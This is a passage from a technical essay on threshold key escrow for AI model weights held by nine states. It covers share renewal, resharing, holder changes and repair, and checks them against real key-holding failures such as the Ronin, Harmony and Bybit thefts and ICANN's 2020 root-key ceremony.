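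In practice the holders create a key pair and publish the public half. The party that has the weights encrypts them with a random key, then encrypts that key with the public half. That party still handles the readable weights and the random key, so the states must make sure it destroys both. But it never learns the private half, and the same key pair can also protect later models built by other developers.

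All the holders must add up the same contributions, or their shares will belong to different keys. If messages are guaranteed to arrive by a known deadline, the holders can wait for every complaint before deciding which contributions to include. Bacho and colleagues say that fewer than half the holders can be dishonest with this guarantee (n ≥ 2f+1), and fewer than a third without it (n ≥ 3f+1). Nine states can therefore tolerate four dishonest members with the guarantee and two without it. *Distributed Key Generation for the Internet*, by Kate and Goldberg, counts absences separately and requires n ≥ 3b + 2a + 1, which is the earlier voting bound without double-dealing states.

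The more generous limit is reasonable for creating the key, because the founders can do this in one building with every delegation present. If something goes wrong, they can start again, because they have not yet encrypted anything with the key.

They should also decide how many contributions to include. Kate and Goldberg's protocol uses one more than the number of dishonest members, so that at least one contribution stays secret. With two dishonest members, that means three contributions, but the three contributors could later work out the key together if they kept their numbers. A 6-of-9 key that must resist five colluders therefore needs contributions from at least six states.

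The protocol by Das and colleagues allows any threshold from f + 1 to n − f, which is three to seven for nine states with f = 2. In their tests on 32 machines around the world, it took about 3 seconds at the lowest threshold and about 40 at the highest, so speed should not be a problem for nine states.

### Renewing shares before a thief has enough

When a key is kept for decades, thieves have time to collect its shares one by one. An intelligence service that steals one share a year can open a 6-of-9 escrow after six years, even if it never has access to more than one state at a time. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed replacing all the shares at regular intervals without changing the key.

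The holders do this by adding a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0, where the sharing polynomial's value is the key. In the small example, the three holders might contribute the lines 2x, 7x and 9x, which add up to 5x (modulo 13).

| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 9x, which still gives the key 7. A thief who stole 11 from holder 1 before the renewal and 12 from holder 2 after it would compute a slope of 1 and a key of 10. The two numbers are compatible with every possible key, because the thief doesn't know what the holders added.

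A dishonest holder could contribute a line that is not zero at x = 0, which would shift the key and make the file unreadable. The other holders can detect this using Feldman's commitments. A holder could also falsely claim to have received a wrong number. The accused holder then publishes the number it sent, with proof that it matches the encrypted message, so everyone can see which of the two lied.

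With renewal, the limit on stolen shares applies to each period instead of the escrow's whole lifetime. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret must last five years, and weekly renewal cuts the time an attacker has to steal enough shares from five years to one week. Renewal does not help against six colluding states, which can open a 6-of-9 escrow at any time.

A break-in during a renewal counts in both the old and the new period, because the thief may see both the old share and the new one. If the states renew every January, a thief who breaks into two states during one renewal, two others that summer and another two during the next renewal has six shares from the period between the two renewals.

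Herzberg and colleagues assume that messages arrive promptly and that fewer than half the holders are corrupted in any period. With nine states, that means at most four corrupted holders, which fits a 5-of-9 key. Kate and Goldberg's version doesn't require messages to arrive by a deadline, and it is subject to the same bound as their key generation.

Renewal also depends on the holders erasing their old shares, which a government cannot prove it has done. A state can use Feldman's commitments to prove that it has a share, but no calculation can rule out a hidden copy. Inspectors can watch a state destroy a storage device, but an official may have copied the contents years before.

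Old shares are useless if fewer than m survive, so only n − m + 1 states have to be honest about erasing theirs. That means four states under a 6-of-9 rule and five under a 5-of-9 rule.

### Why raising the threshold may change nothing

States that start with a 5-of-9 key may later want to require the consent of seven. They must then issue new shares on a polynomial of higher degree, because any five of the existing shares still determine the key even if the treaty is changed to require seven.

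*Threshold Changeable Secret Sharing Scheme and Its Application to Group Authentication* (2019) describes raising a threshold by a method similar to renewal, adding shares of zero that lie on a polynomial of the higher degree. A more general method, resharing, can also lower the threshold or move the key to different holders. Wong, Wang and Wing designed a version for long-term archives in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*.

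In resharing, each old holder splits its own share among the new holders. *How to reshare a secret* (2024) gives the general formula. In the small example, suppose old holders 1 and 2, with shares 11 and 2, want to create a 3-of-4 key. The line through their points meets the vertical axis at 2 × 11 − 2 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13. Holder 1's part of this value is 2 × 11 = 22, or 9 modulo 13, and holder 2's part is −2, or 11 modulo 13. Each chooses a random quadratic with its part as the constant term and sends one point on the curve to each new holder.

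| New holder | From old holder 1 (9 + 2x + 4x²) | From old holder 2 (11 + 3x + 10x²) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 5x + x², so any three of them can recover the key, but two cannot. Nobody rebuilds the key during the change. *Pivot* (2026) adds a proof that each old holder split its own share. Without that proof, a dishonest holder could split an unrelated number and change the key.

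But if old holders 1 and 2 still have the numbers 11 and 2, the two of them can recover 7 exactly as before.

The same applies when nine states raise the threshold from five shares to seven. At least five of them must split their shares, using polynomials of degree six, and all nine receive new ones. If five or more states then erase their old shares, at most four old shares remain, and opening the weights takes seven states. If only four erase theirs, the other five can still open the weights with their old shares and any old copy of the encrypted file, which every state may have.

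A 5-of-9 key already stops four colluders, so the higher threshold matters only against groups of five or six. A group of five that was already planning to collude would keep its old shares. Raising the threshold therefore protects against later thieves and states that later turn dishonest, provided the states were honest when they erased their old shares.

The states could instead decrypt the file and re-encrypt it under a new 7-of-9 key. This leaves the weights unencrypted on a machine during the process, and the old key can still decrypt any old copies. Only models deposited after the change, under a newly created key, get the full protection of the higher threshold.

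Lowering a threshold works even if some holders keep their old shares. Once the states have reshared a 7-of-9 key as a 5-of-9 key, any five can open the weights. Founders who cannot decide between five and seven therefore have a reason to start with seven. But resharing a 7-of-9 key takes seven willing holders, so if three states are already refusing to cooperate, the other six cannot lower the threshold.

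### Replacing holders without creating two escrows

Adding a holder is fairly easy. Kate and Goldberg show how the existing holders can calculate one more point on the polynomial for a newcomer without learning that point or changing their own shares. A 6-of-9 key then becomes a 6-of-10 key.

Removing a holder takes more work because its share can still be combined with everyone else's. The remaining holders have to renew their shares without including it and erase the old ones.

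Adding or removing a member also changes how many faults the group can tolerate. Under Kate and Goldberg's bound, nine states can tolerate two dishonest members and one absent one. If one state leaves, the remaining eight can tolerate either two dishonest members and no absent ones, or one dishonest member and two absent ones. Their protocol requires anyone who proposes an addition or removal to specify whether the limit on dishonest members or the limit on absent members will change, and a treaty could require the same.

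Two different lists of holders contradict each other, so by the test given earlier, the vote on a new list needs overlapping quorums. Suppose the key is 5-of-9 and five signatures approve a list. States 1 to 5 sign a list that keeps them and replaces the other four with newcomers. States 5 to 9 sign a list that keeps them and replaces states 1 to 4 with different newcomers. State 5 signs both, and the two sides cannot compare their lists because messages between them are delayed.

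Each side has five old shares, enough to pass the key to its own successor group. States 1 to 4 split their shares among the members of one group, states 6 to 9 do the same for the other, and state 5 does so for both. There are now two validly appointed groups of nine, each with a working 5-of-9 key. In either group, state 5 and the four newcomers could open the weights without any other founder. A suspension agreed by one group would not stop the other.

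A false release order does damage once, but a group that controls the key can also appoint its own successors. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) describes the same danger in systems where each group of machines creates the keys for the next. If attackers ever control enough members of one group, they can keep control forever.

Lists therefore need at least as many signatures as other decisions that could contradict each other, which means six or seven when there are nine holders. Any two groups of old holders large enough to approve a change must overlap, even if no old holder is also a new holder.

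As with release orders, raising only the key threshold would not solve the problem, because honest states would split their shares for whichever validly signed list reached them first.

Renewals need the same approval. A state left out of a renewal has an old share that can't be combined with the new ones, so a group of states could use a routine renewal to expel a partner.

A safe handover could start with the old holders approving a numbered list of the new members and the new threshold. At least m old holders then split their shares, and the new holders check what they receive. As in key generation, the new holders must then agree on which old holders' contributions to combine, because shares made from different combinations can't be used together. If their messages may be late, this agreement again needs n ≥ 3f+1, where n is now the size of the new group. In *Pivot*, the new group then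 signs a certificate of the commitments to its shares. From that point, data centres should accept orders only from holders on the new list.

The old holders must also choose when to erase their shares. If they wait for the certificate, both the old and new holders can open the weights for a while. Kate and Goldberg avoid such an overlap when renewing shares by deleting the old ones as soon as the renewal starts, and accept that it may then take longer than planned. States that cannot replace a lost key would probably do better to wait for the certificate, since a failed handover could otherwise lock the weights permanently.

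A poorly designed handover can also let colluding members of the old and new groups combine what they know. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example with five members, any three of whom can recover the secret. An attacker who controls two members of the old group and two of the new one has too few in either group to recover the secret, but learns a third share during the transfer.

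CHURP, a protocol for changing groups of holders, prevents this by temporarily raising the number of shares needed from three to five. The blockchain network Oasis has designed a key-management system around periodic CHURP handovers, in which those who deal the new shares delete the data they used. With a 5-of-9 key, the same method would raise the number needed from five to all nine during the handover, so the states should schedule the handover for a time when everyone is in contact.

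### Repairing lost shares while enough remain

Shares can also be lost for good, and losing four would permanently lock a 6-of-9 escrow. As long as m holders still have their shares, they can restore a lost one.

When a state loses its share, Herzberg and colleagues have the states helping to restore it disguise their own shares with a random polynomial that is zero at the lost share's position before sending them. If the helpers sent their shares undisguised, the receiving state could calculate the key.

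In the small example, suppose holder 3 has lost its share, 6. Holders 1 and 2 jointly choose the line 5(x − 3), which is zero at x = 3. It adds 3 to holder 1's share and 8 to holder 2's, so they send 1 and 10 in place of 11 and 2. Holder 3 draws the line through those points, which has a slope of 9. Its value at x = 3 is 19, which is 6 modulo 13, the lost share. At x = 0 the line gives 5 instead of the real key, 7, so holder 3 learns nothing beyond its own share.

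Regular repair makes a large difference over a long period. The table assumes that each share independently has a 2% chance of permanent loss every year, a figure invented for illustration.

| Key | Lasting losses survived before a repair | Permanent lockout within 20 years, with no repairs | Permanent lockout within 20 years, with yearly repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 14% | 0.0008% |
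| 6-of-9 | 3 | 35% | 0.04% |
| 7-of-9 | 2 | 62% | 1.2% |

Without repairs, losses accumulate until too few shares remain. If repairs are made every year, the weights are lost only if several shares disappear in the same year, so a 7-of-9 key with yearly repairs is much safer from permanent loss than a 5-of-9 key without them. But a war or a failure of shared equipment could destroy several shares at once, and repairs would protect much less against that.

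States can replace a lost share only if they know it is missing. The yearly proof that each state still has its share would reveal a loss, so the interval between proofs limits how long losses can accumulate unnoticed.

Temporary absences also reduce the time available for a repair. Suppose a fire and a flood destroy two shares of a 6-of-9 key, and one government then refuses to take part. Six holders can still help, just enough for a repair. If another share is destroyed first, only five can help, and the repair has to wait until the reluctant government agrees to take part. If the reluctant government's share is destroyed too, the weights are lost for good. The states should therefore start a repair after the first loss, even though the escrow could survive two more.

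A missing share may also have been stolen. Repair gives the holder the same share again, and the thief may still have a copy. Herzberg and colleagues therefore renew all the shares after each round of repairs, which makes the stolen copy useless once enough of the other old shares are gone.

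## Checking a threshold against failures of real key-holding schemes

Several organisations already divide control of a valuable key among a group of people or machines, and some have had keys lost or stolen. Their experience is a check on the calculations so far, which assumed how many holders would be dishonest or absent. The table gives the most colluders (m − 1) and absences (n − m) that each rule can tolerate, and what happened.

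| Scheme | Rule | Colluders resisted | Absences survived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IACR election, 2025 | 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 | Lockout |
| Ronin bridge, March 2022 | 5-of-9 | 4 | 4 | Theft of about $620 million |
| Harmony bridge, June 2022 | 2-of-5 | 1 | 3 | Theft of about $100 million |
| Bybit wallet, February 2025 | 3 signatures | 2 | n − 3 | Theft of over $1.4 billion |
| Internet root key, April 2020 | 3-of-7 | 2 | 4 | Signing went ahead |

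### One lost key among three trustees

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, elects its directors with an online voting system called Helios. In 2025 three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee lost his part through what the association's announcement called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (reproduced in Gutmann, *When your security is too secure*, 2025). Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association voided the vote. It arranged a new election in which any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, 2025).

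A 3-of-3 key cannot be used if even one trustee is absent, so this failure was predictable from the threshold. The association had wanted to stop any two trustees from working out the result or reading individual votes without the third. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers considered this a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their key before the count. The chance of a lockout is 5.9% under a 3-of-3 rule and 0.12% under a 2-of-3 rule, about 50 times lower. But under the 2-of-3 rule, two colluding trustees would be enough to use the key. To keep requiring three trustees and still survive one loss, the association would have needed a 3-of-4 rule, which has a 0.23% chance of lockout.

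The software may have limited the choice of threshold. According to Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode with a specialist in voting systems, standard Helios required every trustee's part of the key, although modified versions probably allowed lower thresholds. States should check that their software supports a threshold before they write it into a treaty.

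The IACR's members could vote again, but states that lost a 9-of-9 key after destroying every readable copy of the weights would have to retrain the model.

### Many keys, one company

Ronin and Harmony's Horizon were blockchain bridges, services that lock up coins on one blockchain and issue matching ones on another. A bridge pays out a withdrawal when at least m signers approve it. The signers never combine their keys, but a thief with m of those keys can empty the bridge, just as a thief with m key shares can open an escrow.

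Ronin needed signatures from five of its nine validator machines to approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the company that ran Ronin, controlled four. The Axie DAO, a separate organisation linked to the company's game Axie Infinity, controlled another. In November 2021 the DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with a surge of users, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

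On 23 March 2022 attackers used it to steal 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin tied to the dollar. Kharif and Shukla (2022), in *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge*, put the loss at about $620 million. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attackers had compromised one Sky Mavis employee and moved through the company's systems to its four validators. From there they could also obtain the DAO's signature.

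A 5-of-9 rule resists collusion among the holders of any four keys, and Sky Mavis officially had four. Under the earlier rule for a state with several shares, the threshold had to be at least five to stop the company from acting alone and at most five to let the others act without it, so five was the only choice. The forgotten permission gave the company a fifth key, and then no threshold could meet both conditions.

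Sky Mavis said it had chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the blockchain, so the bridge had to work without them. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. That would have stopped thieves with five keys, but the bridge stops if more than one of the nine validators is unavailable. If one company still ran four of them, a failure of its systems would now halt the bridge.

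Sky Mavis also blamed the small number of validators and began adding more, with a target of 21. If it kept four of the 21 keys, any threshold from 5 to 17 would meet both conditions. The new validators would help only if an intruder at the company could not reach them too.

Harmony's bridge lost about $100 million three months later. *Explained*, by the security company Halborn, gives the rule as 2-of-5, while Kharif and Shukla quote an expert who counted four signers. Either way, two stolen keys were enough. The founder of the investment firm Chainstride Capital had publicly warned of this weakness in April, according to The Defiant's *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges*.

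Harmony later required four of the five signers, but the low threshold was only part of the problem. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, the company said it had stored the keys itself, encrypted each one twice and ensured that no single machine could read more than one. The attackers still decrypted "a number of these keys", so it is unclear whether a 4-of-5 rule would have stopped them. Storing keys on separate machines makes theft harder, but the keys do not have independent holders if one company runs all the machines.

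### Honest signers who saw a false screen

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025, although nobody stole its signers' keys. Three authorised people provided the three signatures its wallet required.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack. Bybit's signers approved payments through a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's machine and altered the page's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the code had them sign a different transaction. It restored the original details before passing the request to the next signer.

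The substituted transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written, and they then withdrew the money. Investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, according to Bybit (2025).

Bybit's signers all relied on the same web page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out, and the attackers showed them a false version of it. A rule requiring six signatures would only have meant showing the false page to three more people. In the terms used for the escrow, any threshold should have been safe, because none of the holders was dishonest, double-dealing or absent.

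Extra signers help only if they check what they are signing in a different way from the others. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the signers did not verify the full transaction details on the hardware device used for signing. Rivas and colleagues add that those details were hard to read and resembled an earlier, legitimate Bybit transaction. If each signer had independently had a one-in-five chance of noticing the fraud, three signers would have missed it 51% of the time and six signers 26% of the time. Adding signers barely changes the odds if they all trust the same screen.

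An attacker could use the same trick when an escrow renews its key shares. The governments would believe they were approving a routine renewal for the existing holders, but the order they signed would name different holders. The attacker would gain lasting control, as with Bybit's wallet.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet whose transactions people can read, and a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. For an escrow, the orders could be short enough to read in full. Each state could use software written by its own experts, rather than a shared website, to check the exact text it was about to sign.

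### How the internet's root key survived 2020

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, has to bring key holders together, normally once a quarter, for filmed ceremonies at which it uses the root key. This key is at the top of a chain of digital signatures that a computer can use to check that the answer is genuine when it looks up a web address. ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices.

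IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part in activating a device. Another key protects the backups, and rebuilding it takes five of seven shares. The crypto officers and the people who hold the shares must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its subsidiary that operates the root key, or the registry company Verisign.

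Signing has to happen on schedule, so it uses a 3-of-7 threshold, which tolerates four absences but protects against only two colluders. Recovery should rarely be necessary, so its 5-of-7 threshold allows only two absences in order to protect against four colluders. States could similarly require fewer keys for routine tasks that cannot expose the weights, and more for opening the file.

The pandemic tested the signing rule in 2020. The next ceremony was due on 23 April in Virginia, and the existing signatures would expire at the start of July. Three weeks before the ceremony, Kim Davies of IANA wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that he was not confident of reaching the normal quorum. He cited personal withdrawals, government and company restrictions, and a lack of flights. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if the ceremony could not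 take place, according to *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020).

Travel restrictions threatened all seven officers at once. If each officer had a 10% chance of being absent, independently of the others, the chance of losing five or more would have been about one in 5,700. Choosing holders from different countries protects against a local disaster, but it makes a ceremony more vulnerable to a worldwide halt in travel.

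ICANN moved the ceremony to California and allowed only seven people into the building, while others took part remotely, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020). The officers carry keys to the safe deposit boxes where ICANN stores the cards that activate the devices. Four of them sent their keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags (The Register, 2020), and staff acted in their place. The ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, so ICANN could hold the next one later.

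This kept the system running but weakened its protection against collusion. ICANN's staff had the keys of four officers, one more than they needed to activate a device. To limit the risk, ICANN gave the keys to four different people, let the officers watch the bags being opened, and planned to return the keys by courier afterwards. Under pressure, the Axie DAO had also lent its signing power to an operator, but the permission stayed active for three months after it was no longer needed.

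ICANN had also considered drilling the boxes open. Whoever controls the building can get past a threshold that depends on locked boxes, and a country that hosted all nine states' escrowed shares could do the same.

A threshold that tolerates n − m absences does not protect against a failure that stops every holder at once. In February 2020, for example, ICANN could not open one of its own safes, according to Murphy.

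### A checklist for a proposed threshold

These cases suggest four checks. The last column applies them to the nine-state example with a 6-of-9 key.

| Check | What an m-of-n key requires | With a 6-of-9 key |
|---|---|---|
| Independent holders | No party can obtain m shares or withhold more than n − m | One party controls at most three shares |
| Shared suppliers | The same limits apply to all the customers of one supplier | At least three suppliers, each serving three states |
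| Rehearsed openings | Any m holders can open a test file without the others | Any six states succeed with three missing |
| Lost shares | Holders regularly prove possession and replace losses early | Repairs begin after the first loss |

**Independent holders.** Whether Forethought's plan passes the first check depends on who can reach the shares, even though each founder would have only one. If five partners stored theirs with an American cloud company, the US government could order the company to hand them over and would then have six, including its own.

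A lockout could happen even if fewer states shared a vault. If three partners used the American company and Washington ordered it to stop serving foreign customers, four shares would be missing and the other five states could not open the weights. At most two partners could safely use the company. The founders should therefore find out who administers each vault and who else can act for each state, and set an expiry date for every delegation of authority.

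Political ties can also make separate holders act together. If the five Anglophone states would withdraw as a group, the 6-of-9 rule fails this check, as the earlier analysis of blocs showed.

IANA's policy covers devices from two product lines, Keyper and Thales Luna. Two makers would not be enough for nine states with one device each, because one maker would supply at least five of the devices, and a faulty update that disabled them would leave at most four shares.

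Each state could keep a second copy of its share on the other make of device. That would protect against a faulty update, but a flaw that exposed the contents of either make would then reveal all nine shares. Having three makers supply three states each would avoid both problems.

Devices that sign orders need to come from a wider range of makers. Under a six-signature rule, three states whose devices secretly signed both "release" and "suspend" could make both orders valid. Under a seven-signature rule, three disabled devices could block every vote. Each maker should therefore supply at most two states, which requires at least five makers. If the founders cannot find five they trust, they could at least keep a paper record of each vote and compare it with the signed order before anyone acts on it.

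Using different kinds of vault also does not protect the machine that combines the shares. All the states depend on that machine during an opening, much as all of Bybit's signers depended on one web page. Each delegation should be able to inspect the machine beforehand.

ICANN's regular key-signing ceremonies can reveal a jammed safe or an unavailable officer before an emergency. According to LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, four officers took part in the 57th ceremony, one more than the required three. An escrow of model weights might stay closed for years, so its staff could change and its equipment could fail without anyone noticing.

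The states should not practise with the real shares, because whoever controlled the machine used in the rehearsal could copy them. They could instead create a second key for a worthless file and store its shares in the same kind of vault, under the same staff. Some rehearsals should leave out three states chosen at random.

Five years of successful quarterly rehearsals would not rule out a 14% chance of failure each time, because at that rate 20 rehearsals in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. The rehearsals would, however, give a record of how states responded to at least 120 requests to take part (six or more per rehearsal), which could replace the invented 10% absence rate used earlier.

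IANA's policy requires holders of recovery shares to prove every year that they still have their shares. It also requires written procedures for the permanent loss of two to four shares, and for the loss of more than four. Under a 5-of-7 rule, once two shares are lost, recovery needs all five that remain.

ICANN can lose more than two recovery shares and still have the key, because its working devices contain it. The nine states would have no working copy, so they should begin the repair described earlier as soon as one share is missing.

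### Why states may fail differently

The FBI attributed all three cryptocurrency thefts to North Korean hackers. It blamed the Lazarus Group for the Ronin theft. *FBI Says N. Korea-Related Hacker Group Behind Crypto Firm Heist* (Claims Journal, 2023) reports that it blamed the same group for Harmony, and *The Bybit Heist* (Wilson Center) reports that it blamed a unit of North Korean intelligence for Bybit. The thefts are therefore useful evidence of how a hostile state might attack an escrow from outside.

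These thefts are much weaker evidence of how the holders themselves might behave. The attackers stole keys or deceived the people who had them, and nobody is known to have handed over a key as a matter of policy. Six governments could decide to do that in a single meeting. Separate vaults and different suppliers would not stop them, and the thefts can't be used to estimate how likely such a decision is.

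ICANN's experience is a similarly limited guide. The officers who could not travel in 2020 sent their keys because they still wanted the ceremony to succeed. A government that opposed unlocking the weights would not send its share. Delegation can therefore help a willing state that is cut off, but only spare shares can make up for one that refuses.

ICANN could also prepare signatures months in advance because each has a narrow purpose and a short validity period. Its current policy limits that period to 21 days. States cannot safely unlock the weights early as a precaution, because the unlocked copy would remain usable after the emergency passed.

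A leak from an escrow would also be harder to notice than a theft of money. Sky Mavis discovered the Ronin theft six days after it happened, when a customer could not withdraw funds. Someone who copied an AI model would leave the original in place, so no customer would report it missing. Years without a known leak would therefore be only weak evidence that a threshold had worked.
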